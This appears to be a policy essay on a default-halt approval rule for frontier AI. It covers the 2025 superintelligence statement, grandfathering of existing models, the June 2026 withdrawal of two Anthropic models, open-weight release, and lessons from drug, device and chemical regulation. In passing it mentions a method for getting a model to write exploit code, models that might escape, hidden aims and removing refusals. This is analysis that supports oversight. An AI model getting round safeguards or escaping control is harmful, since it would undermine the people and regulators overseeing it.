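In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

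Signatories and critics disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to the condition for lifting the prohibition. He would have kept quiet about a statement that people should never build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under a prohibition that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had assumed the condition was a compromise for people like Ball.

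Mowshowitz, another signatory, reads the statement as forbidding work that might plausibly produce a superintelligence until someone makes a strong case for it. That would be close to a default-halt rule, but the wording requires a broad scientific consensus. A developer can submit a strong case to a reviewer but not a consensus, and no official has the job of declaring that a consensus exists. If 80 per cent of researchers were satisfied and 20 per cent feared extinction, people could argue for years about whether that was broad enough.

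Developers have even less control over public support. Voters might oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose their jobs, which a safety case can't address. There is a respectable argument for asking them anyway, since a technology that could change everyone's life raises more than safety questions. But a halt that can't end without public support could last long after scientists are satisfied about safety, for the same reason the whaling moratorium has lasted.

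The two kinds of condition also give companies different incentives. A developer that can pass a test by itself has a commercial reason to spend money on safety. If it must instead help build a consensus across the field that superintelligence can be safe, much of the benefit goes to rivals who spent nothing. But requiring a consensus has a clear advantage, because a whole field would be much harder to win over than a single reviewer.

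Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, has since proposed wording with a test for each developer (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). His wording would let work continue on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Companies could develop more capable systems only if they "can demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there is enough alignment, control and oversight.

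Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, prefers Aguirre's wording to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would impose a pause until a new agency has rules and would also permanently ban superintelligence. He accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But only another act of Congress could undo the ban, whereas Aguirre's wording sets a high standard for companies and gives them a reason to try to meet it.

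A law could combine both ideas by requiring broad agreement among scientists on the standard itself, then requiring each developer to meet that standard for its own system. Scientists would have to agree on the standard only once and could revise it as they learned more. Until they agreed on a standard for superintelligence, nobody could legally build it, but people would at least know whose agreement was missing and on what.

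### Keeping the halt conditional

A published standard is the most direct protection against a regulator that refuses everything. In the example about blame, the regulator privately wanted a risk below 1 in 100,000 when 1 in 1,000 would have served the public. If the law set the limit at 1 in 1,000 and required the regulator to approve any case that met it, a court could overturn a refusal based on the stricter figure. But developers will work towards whatever is in the standard, and a danger that nobody listed may get through. The regulator therefore also needs the power to refuse a case because of an unlisted danger. To stop the regulator from using that power as an excuse, the law could make such a refusal lapse after six months unless the regulator adds the danger and a test for it to the standard.

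If no developer can yet meet the standard, publicly funded safety research shortens the halt. But this research would need an exception for supervised work on very capable models, and each exception leaves a dangerous model that someone could steal or that could escape. Safety research can also make models more capable, for example by making them better at following instructions. Confining the research to a few well-guarded sites would limit the danger, but fewer researchers could take part.

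A regulator should have a deadline for publishing the standard and for giving written reasons when it refuses a case, because a developer can't repair a case without knowing what was wrong with it. Courts could enforce both deadlines, but a missed deadline, like a late decision on a case, shouldn't let work start. Officials hurrying to meet a deadline may also publish a poor standard. Some legislators would go further and have the whole halt expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. That would prevent a permanent ban, but development would resume on that date regardless of what anyone had learned about safety. Companies could wait for the date and lobby against renewal in the meantime.

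Graded approvals let a regulator allow a limited release when it can't approve a full one. Heron's flawed case, for example, left a yearly risk of about 43 in a million against a limit of 5 in a million, so a rule that allowed only approval or refusal would require a refusal. But if the developer released Heron to only a tenth as many customers, and a tenth as many would-be attackers got access, the risk would fall to about 4 in a million. The reviewer could approve that smaller release while the developer fixed the flaw.

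The smaller release reduces only the dangers that grow with the number of customers. A model that might escape could do so from a small trial as easily as from a large one. Small expansions can also add up, so the reviewer should compare each one with the original limit rather than the most recent one.

Periodic review is useful only if it leads to a decision. The rule could require the reviewer to examine each requirement every two years and either confirm it with current evidence or relax it. Industry would lobby hard at every review, and some requirements would be dropped without evidence against them. The reviewer would also need new evidence. Biologists could relax their guidelines because they had spent years doing contained experiments. A complete halt on frontier development would produce no accidents but also very little information, so two years without an accident shouldn't count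 as a reason to lift it.

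## Models already in use and open-weight models

When a default-halt rule takes effect, people will already be using frontier models that have no approved safety case. The law could exempt these models, which lawyers call grandfathering. It could also set a deadline for getting a safety case approved, as Britain did for working oil platforms, or take the models out of use until their cases are approved. Open-weight models that are already public pose a special problem because nobody can recall the copies.

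### Old chemicals and old drugs

The 1976 US chemicals law left about 62,000 existing substances in use without review. According to EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, the agency put them on the official inventory "without considering whether the chemicals were hazardous". It could control one of them only if it found that the substance would present an unreasonable risk.

In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) told the Senate on behalf of the Government Accountability Office that the EPA had used this law to require tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals, and to ban or restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Before ordering a test, the EPA had to make much the same findings as it needed to stop a new chemical, then issue a rule, which could take two to ten years. Over the same period, it acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals.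 The EPA needed less evidence to act against new chemicals, which probably explains this gap better than any difference in danger.

The exemption also helped incumbents. Manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews had kept them out of the market, which could favour existing chemicals over safer new ones, according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* (2025). Exempt chemicals also stayed in use. *How American Industry Skips Some Chemical Safety Checks*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, found that half of the chemicals that companies made or imported in large quantities were replaced between 1986 and 2011, but that most of the replacements were exempt too. In 2016 Congress finally set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals, starting with ten. The EPA missed most of the deadlines, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

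An exemption for AI models already in use could have the same effect. Suppose the limit on annual risk is 5 in a million, an exempt model's risk is 40 in a million, and its proposed replacement's risk is 10 in a million. The reviewer has to refuse the replacement, so customers keep using a model that is four times as dangerous.

In 1962 Congress required companies to show that drugs already on sale worked, and the FDA could withdraw approval if they could not. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts. Between 1966 and 1969 the panels examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA.

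| | Old chemicals | Old drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | About 62,000 | About 4,000 |
| What the law required for a product to leave the market | Proof of unreasonable risk | A lack of substantial evidence that it worked |
| Outcome | Five chemicals or groups restricted by 2006 | About a third judged ineffective |
| Speed | Fewer than 200 tested in 27 years | 98 per cent of the review finished by 1984 |

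The burden of proof probably explains much of the difference, though the FDA also had far fewer products to review and the drugs came with some data.

The last 2 per cent of the drug review has taken much longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision dated 27 May 2026 on a group of hormone tablets, more than 63 years after the law passed. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines. Drugs can stay on sale in the meantime, so a company with a weak drug gains from delay.

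Reviewers can also approve a product too easily. In the early 1970s, a panel considered 14 studies of the decongestant phenylephrine, most of them funded by its manufacturer. Only a few showed any benefit, but the panel accepted the drug, and it stayed on the market for another 50 years, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

Developers could keep an exempt model competitive with new tools and further training, and never submit a safety case, even though frontier models go out of date much faster than chemicals or drugs. If the law exempts anything, it should exempt a fixed version of a model with its existing tools and safeguards, and only until a set date. The law should also cover close copies. The drug review had to deal with even more products that companies had sold without approval because they resembled approved ones, and retrained versions of an exempt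 model could multiply in the same way.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The strictest option is to withdraw existing models until their developers show they are safe. The United States had some experience with a forced withdrawal in June 2026, though under export controls rather than a safety law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

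Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:58 pm, and a minute later the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. In this case, then, the developer stopped a hosted model within about four and a half hours of receiving an order.

Restarting the models took much longer. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the method enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time. The government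 let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the withdrawal may have done little to improve safety. But the order didn't explain the government's concern in detail, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

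Anthropic also objected to the standard. It argued that treating every narrow way around a safeguard as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a fair objection to a rule that allows no failures, but under a risk limit, a recall would depend on how much harm the failure could lead to.

The withdrawal harmed some people who defend computer systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order cut off foreign partners who were using the models for this work. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier model, so the example shows what such models can do for defenders rather than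 what defenders lost in June.

Customers abroad may also stop trusting a service that a foreign government can turn off. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said this would make American AI harder to sell. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called the order a "very blunt instrument" and feared that users would turn to Chinese models. Both were making predictions, and neither gave figures for customers who had left.

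Withdrawing every existing frontier model on the same day would be far more disruptive than the June withdrawal. The models withdrawn in June were three days old, so few businesses could have come to depend on them, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing all frontier models at once would leave no fallback of similar quality and could push customers towards copies of open-weight models that nobody had reviewed.

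The government also had to stretch its powers to issue the order, which Rozenshtein describes as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls best fit the transfer of a model's parameters. A hosted model's parameters stay on the developer's computers, and it is far from clear that using the model remotely counts as an export. A default-halt law should give the government direct power to stop a model and set out what the developer must show before the model can return to use. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft bill would bar officials from suspending a model themselves, which would have prevented a repeat of the June order.

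### A deadline that reviewers can meet

Setting a deadline for models already in use avoids both exempting them permanently and withdrawing them suddenly. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for publishing documents, giving a large developer a year after enactment to publish a safety framework that applies to each of its frontier models. An approval rule would need more time, because someone has to review the safety cases.

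Suppose 60 models are in use when the rule takes effect and developers propose 20 new ones a year. If each review takes 40 person-months, 67 reviewers can handle only the new models. Twice as many could also review the 60 existing models within three years. The regulator would need about 267 reviewers to review all 80 models in the first year.

A regulator could reduce the work of reviewing models already in use by starting with the most capable ones. If a developer shows that its strongest model lacks a dangerous ability, its weaker models probably lack it too, though the regulator would have to check for differences in training. Many developers would retire old models rather than write safety cases for them.

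If a developer files a complete case on time and the regulator is late to decide, the law could let the existing service continue during the review but bar new features and new customers. Existing users would keep a tool they depend on, and the developer would have a reason to want a decision. This extension also needs an end date, or existing models could stay in use indefinitely, like the drugs with open proceedings. In the meantime, an emergency order could still stop a model that looked dangerous.

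### Why approval has to come before open release

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't see how people use the model, add safeguards or turn it off. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI describes open release as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An order like the one in June would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters on 9 June.

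A safety case is much harder to make for an open-weight model. The developer of Heron, an invented model, argued that Heron can't give an attacker enough help, and that if it could, the safeguards would prevent it from doing so. Those safeguards are identity checks and filters that run on the developer's computers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them. The developer then has only the argument that Heron can't give an attacker enough help.

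Suppose ten would-be attackers a year use the downloaded model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success if that argument is wrong. Suppose also that it has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, as before. The yearly risk is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 0.00096

or about 960 in a million, roughly 190 times Heron's limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to show that its argument has less than about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being wrong.

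The case would also have to remain valid for much longer. Heron's approval for online access covered one year, after which the reviewer could demand new evidence. An approval for open release would have to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, even though other people's tools and training methods will improve.

A reviewer therefore has to judge the model by what it could do after any changes people could foreseeably make. Testers should train away its refusals, train it further on dangerous subjects, connect it to other software and then repeat the capability tests. The law should specify how much effort they must make. A budget of $100,000, for example, would cover what a small criminal group might do, while a government with billions to spend could probably train its own model anyway. Testers can't try methods that nobody has invented yet, so the safety case needs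 a wide margin for error.

Approval for online access shouldn't carry over to open release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill also covers open-source release, according to Biometric Update.

### How far open models trail

Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its overall index since January. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months.

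These estimates may be a little low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open model at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected. American companies publish open models too, but the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in November that the United States had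 no competitive alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

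### Options for open release

| Option | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | Meet the same risk limit as for a hosted model | Few highly capable models could meet it without safeguards |
| A stricter case | Meet a lower risk limit, or give stronger evidence | A safe model may stay closed because the evidence falls slightly short |
| A delay | Wait a set time after a closed model reaches the same level | The model comes out even if it is still dangerous |
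| An exemption below the frontier | Nothing, if the model is weak enough | Yesterday's frontier may already be dangerous |

Supporters of open models argue that these models let people adapt AI to their own needs and work together more easily. Independent researchers can also examine them closely. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* could compare 37 models because their parameters were public. If only a few companies are allowed to offer advanced AI, everyone else depends on their prices and decisions.

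Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also thinks open models help defenders. His company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself in the incident involving an OpenAI agent, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

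Both are probably right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has many skilled engineers who can use a new model immediately, whereas most hospitals must wait for someone else to supply a fix. Delangue's argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can update people's immune systems the way a company updates its software.

A delay is most useful against hacking. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. But this works only if defenders get that access and use the time. A delay does little about a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, because the model would be about as dangerous after six months as before.

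Exempting models below the frontier would spare universities and small companies much work. But the law should define the exemption by a fixed level of capability, not by how far a model trails the best one. Suppose models a year behind the frontier are exempt, and a closed model first becomes able to help a novice build a biological weapon in June 2027. An open model with the same ability would become exempt in June 2028, even though the weapon would be just as deadly.

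The best choice seems to be the same risk limit for open and closed models, with a fixed exemption for models that are clearly too weak to pose a significant risk. Open release would then require a stronger case only because there are fewer safeguards. Advocates of open models could fairly object that this would keep many useful models closed. Developers could still offer those models online or give approved researchers access in secured facilities, but users would lose some of the independence that makes open models valuable.

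A developer might also argue that its model adds no danger because an equally capable one is already public. This argument is stronger if the public model is open-weight rather than hosted, since copies of its weights can't be recalled. The reviewer should still compare the two models after modifying them, because models with similar benchmark scores may differ in how easily someone can train them to do harm.

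### Weights published abroad

A national rule can require approval before a domestic developer publishes a model, but it can't stop a foreign company from publishing one. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that an American ban on Chinese models could be nearly impossible to enforce because their parameters can be downloaded. The government can order a website to remove the files, but people who already have them can pass them on.

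The US government has considered less direct measures. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), it looked at restricting government purchases, issuing security warnings, and putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect block American access to their technology without a licence. By mid-October it had not put the open-model developers on the list, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The White House's voluntary testing framework didn't cover open models either, according to The Next Web.

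Restrictions become more expensive the longer they are delayed. The House committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. The committee compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it. Software is easier to replace than radio masts, but a company first has to know which of its products contain the model.

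A default-halt rule could apply to commercial use within the country, wherever the model came from. A cloud company that wanted to offer a foreign frontier model, or a business that wanted to build one into a product, would need an approved safety case, much as REACH makes importers register chemicals. Without this requirement, foreign models would have an advantage over domestic ones that had to pass a review. A company importing a model can test the published version but may know little about its training data, so it could find the safety case harder to make than the original developer would.

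The largest models are easier to control in this way because they need expensive computers. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want to run it will rent those chips, and a government can regulate the companies that rent them out. This control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

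Governments and developers can also slow the progress of foreign models. A developer can build a strong model cheaply by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a better one. The House committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities taken from American models. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic added protections against distillation, including a limit on how users can edit past conversations to draw out the model's reasoning. Such measures may widen the gap, but they don't affect what foreign developers discover for themselves or the models those developers have already published.

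These rules do not prevent a criminal from downloading a dangerous foreign model and running it in private. Only the country where a developer works can require the developer to get approval before it releases a model's parameters, and the developers of the strongest open models in late 2026 work in China.

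## How the rule changes what developers spend and test

A national rule can't bind foreign developers, but it gives domestic ones a financial reason to test their models. A developer allowed to release a model without evidence of safety has a financial reason to avoid thorough tests, because they might reveal a problem that stops the release. Under a default halt, the developer can't earn money from the model until it tests it.

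In a made-up example, releasing a model is worth 100 to its developer. Testing costs 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a danger that stops the release. If the developer doesn't test, nobody finds out.

| Rule | Developer tests | Developer doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Danger-triggered, with voluntary testing | 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 | 100 |
| Default-halt | 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 | 0 |

Under the danger-triggered rule, testing leaves the developer 25 worse off, of which only 5 is the cost of the tests and 20 is the expected loss from a cancelled release. Making tests cheaper therefore wouldn't help much, since even free tests would leave the developer with 80 instead of 100. Under the default halt, the developer would pay up to 80 for tests that could get the model approved.

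The default halt can also make it profitable to build a safer model. Suppose the developer could spend another 10 on safeguards that cut the chance of a danger from 20 to 5 per cent. Under the default halt, it would then earn 95 − 5 − 10 = 80, more than the 75 it would earn without the safeguards. Under the danger-triggered rule, a developer that skips the tests would earn 90 with the safeguards and 100 without them.

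Real developers do run voluntary tests, because they care about their reputations and many of their staff care about safety. The example covers only the financial incentive.

### Compulsory tests and liability

A danger-triggered law could require every developer to run the same thorough tests. The developer would then earn 75 under either rule.

The gap returns if developers can choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose a weak test costs 1 and detects a quarter of the dangers, so it stops only 5 per cent of releases. If the law accepts any test, a developer who uses the weak one earns 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 94 on average.

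A default halt solves this problem only if reviewers can recognise a weak test. A developer that can submit only once does better with the thorough test if reviewers refuse more than a fifth of the cases that rest on weak tests. If it can run the thorough test after a refusal and try again, it does better by submitting the weak case first whenever reviewers accept more than about 4 per cent of such cases. If each refusal also brought a delay worth 10, that threshold would rise to about 35 per cent. A reviewer that sends faulty cases back for repair should therefore attach a penalty to each refusal, such as making the developer queue again, even though this also punishes honest mistakes.

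Some opponents of advance approval would rely on lawsuits instead. In September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them. From 9 December, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

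Liability gives a developer a reason to test if the expected damages are large enough. Suppose that, in the example, one in ten dangerous models causes a disaster. An untested model then has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, and the developer will prefer to test only if it expects to pay more than 1,250 in damages when a disaster happens, or 12.5 times what the release is worth. Liability might therefore work for a fault that costs customers money, but it works much less well for a pandemic, because the company would go bankrupt before it could pay the damages.

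A country can require approval and still hold companies liable, as the United States does with drugs, though Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, describe the two systems as uncoordinated. An AI law could address part of Sacks's objection by stating that approval is no defence in a lawsuit.

### Paying for persuasion

Developers might also spend money on getting approval without making the model safer, for example by hiring former officials, commissioning friendly experts or lobbying for an easier standard. If spending 10 on persuasion got an untested model approved nine times out of ten, the developer would earn 80 on average, more than the 75 it would earn from honest testing.

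Drug regulators limit this by deciding what counts as good evidence before companies collect it. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to a well-known critic of the agency, compares the FDA to a referee that sets the quality of trials in advance. Without a referee, it argues, cheap, poor trials drive out expensive, good ones. An AI regulator could likewise set standards for tests of whether a model can write attack code. It would have more trouble setting them for tests for hidden aims, because scientists don't yet agree on what makes such a test good.

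Companies may also benefit from a strict regulator. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, describes a Mrs Carlill, who in 1891 bought a "carbolic smoke ball" that its maker claimed would prevent influenza, used it as directed, and caught influenza anyway. When buyers can't tell good medicines from useless ones, they won't pay much for either, and the makers of good medicines leave the market. Official approval shows buyers which drugs work, and Katz argues that it may therefore encourage innovation. He suggested this as a topic for further research and did not measure the effect.

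In the example, the developer would prefer this system to releasing without tests only if approval raised the value of a release from 100 to at least about 131. Banks and hospitals might well pay extra for an approved model. But most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be the developer's customers, so the amount customers would pay for safety would reflect only a small part of the danger.

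### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of how much a reversed burden of proof reduces innovation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 studied the 1962 law that made American companies show that new drugs work. He built a statistical model that fit the number of new drugs before 1962 well, then used it to estimate how many there would have been without the law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay critical of the FDA, reports his estimate as 41 a year, close to the earlier average of 40. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

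Peltzman also looked for benefits. He reasoned that if the law was keeping useless drugs out, the new drugs that got through should be better on average and win a larger share of the market than new drugs had before. He found little sign of this, and concluded that patients lost far more by going without new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that he estimated the net cost to be about the same as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions. According to Katz, he estimated in a larger study the next year that a two-year delay in treatments for heart disease and cancer would cause more than 100,000 deaths.

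His critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline. The economic historian Peter Temin pointed out that officials applied it gradually over several years, so it could hardly explain a sudden drop in the early 1960s. Companies might also have run out of easy discoveries after a very productive decade, and thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious. Advances in pharmacology might have made each new drug more expensive to develop. The drugs that disappeared may also have all been unimportant.

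Henry Grabowski and two colleagues tested these explanations in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof that drugs work until 1971. If scientists were simply running out of ideas, both countries should have suffered equally. Danzon and Keuffel report what they found:

- New drugs in the United States fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.
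- The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but only threefold in Britain.
- The law multiplied the research cost of each new American drug by about 2.3.
- The share of sales that came from new drugs fell from 20 to 5.5 per cent, so important drugs must have been disappearing as well as minor ones.

The threefold fall in Britain suggests that a large part of the American decline would have happened without the law. But British companies wanted to sell in the United States, the world's largest market, so American rules affected them too, and the comparison may understate the law's effect.

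Some of the decline was also intended, since the FDA later found about a third of the older drugs ineffective. Removing a third of 40 new drugs a year would leave about 27, still well above 16. The law therefore probably kept out some useful drugs, though fewer than Peltzman thought.

The decline did not last. According to Katz, approvals averaged 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, as companies adapted to the rules and biology advanced. Reviews also got faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees. The median review of a high-priority drug took 14.9 months in 1993 and 6.7 months in 2003. The economist Mary Olson estimated that the faster reviews led to at least 60 per cent more reports of serious side effects. Even on her most conservative assumptions, these side effects offset only 8 per cent of the years of life gained from faster reviews.

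An AI rule would probably have some of the same effects. Each frontier model would cost more, there would be fewer of them, and a regulator with money from fees could shorten the delay. The early decline in new models might be worse than the decline in new drugs was, because AI developers have no equivalent of the controlled trial.

The balance of costs and benefits carries over much less well. Peltzman used market shares to look for the main benefit, money not wasted on useless drugs, but the main benefit of an AI rule would be preventing a disaster, which would never appear in sales figures. Olson's result has the same limit, because side effects accumulate one patient at a time, while a single wrongly approved model might do enough harm to outweigh the good from all the faster reviews. People also disagree about whether fewer frontier models would be a loss, since anyone who wants to pace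 AI development would count part of the decline as a success.

### First-of-a-kind medical devices

Medical devices are in some ways a better comparison than drugs, because they vary more and reviewers often have no settled way to assess a new kind. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) uses American approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new category with the next company's device. The pioneer waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval. The published version (2017) estimates that this delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

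Stern found that the wait depended mainly on whether the regulator had explained what it wanted, and had little to do with how novel the device was. After the regulator published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would assess it, approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent.

The first developer to submit a safety case for a new capability would pay for teaching the reviewers, and its rivals would benefit. This would apply to nearly every frontier model. Some developers might then prefer to go second. That would slow the frontier a little, which supporters of pacing may like, but it would also give the developer with the best safety team less reason to go first. Publishing a standard early would reduce the problem, and a regulator could also charge the first developer a lower fee.

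*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some types of medical device and not others. There were more and better new products among the relaxed types than among the rest, more companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures using those devices fell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises the research as evidence that deregulation can even make products safer. It estimates that regulation prevents up to $55 billion in benefits a year if the pattern holds for all 2,500 types of medium-risk device. The safety improvement may have come from better devices replacing worse ones, or from makers having more to fear from lawsuits. The lawsuit explanation would support Sacks.

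By contrast, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* estimates that Europe could have raised the value of its device market by 20 per cent by requiring more testing before sale. The paper compares Europe with the United States, which required more testing, and finds that American requirements were close to the best level. It also estimates that with no information from required tests, the risk would be so great that the market would shut down.

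Both results could be right. The FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it already understood, so Rogers's findings are a good reason to lighten an AI rule once reviewers have experience with a type of model, but not to start without a rule.

*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that a slow assessment uses up the life of a device's patent. It cites a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent. Delay may hurt AI developers differently, because a frontier model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it, which may take only months. If a model has 12 months before a rival overtakes it, a three-month review uses up a quarter of that time. But if every rival also has to wait three months, the developer still gets its full 12 months, starting later. The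 loss is therefore greatest when some competitors don't have to wait.

### What companies produced under REACH

The European chemicals law, REACH, shows that companies will produce a great deal of data if they can't sell without it. Companies have submitted files on more than 20,000 substances under REACH, while American officials managed to require tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals under the 1976 law. These numbers measure different things, since a REACH file can contain old studies or comparisons with similar substances instead of new tests, but the difference is in the direction we would expect.

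But REACH lets companies sell a chemical if its file is complete, not if its data are good, so it also produced files with gaps in their data. An AI rule that only required developers to fill in every section of a safety case would probably have the same result, especially now that AI can fill in the sections.

### Small developers and large ones

Testing and paperwork cost about the same however many customers a product has. In the example, a release worth less than 6.25 would never recover the cost of its tests, so the developer would drop it. Danzon and Keuffel describe this effect on drugs for rare diseases, which companies neglected because few patients would buy them.

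In 1983 Congress offered makers of drugs for rare diseases seven years without competition from similar drugs and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical tests. By 1998 there were more than five times as many of these drugs as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Some of the drugs for rare diseases also had large markets, so companies would probably have developed them anyway.

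The evidence on medical devices suggests that approval rules hurt small companies more than large ones. Stern found that financially constrained companies were 25 to 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among the companies that followed them. In Rogers's study, small and inexperienced companies gained most when the rules were relaxed. But Danzon and Keuffel note that thousands of small companies entered the heavily regulated drug industry in the two decades before their survey.

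The cost of a review is unlikely to matter much at the AI frontier. On the earlier assumptions about reviewers' time and pay, each review would cost about $1.7 million. Even if the developer spent ten times as much on writing its case, the total would be under 2 per cent of a $1 billion AI budget. A long delay could do more damage than the cost, especially to a new company with no other products to sell while it waits. Large developers would also learn from each review what the next one will require. An exemption for models well below the frontier wouldn't help a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier.

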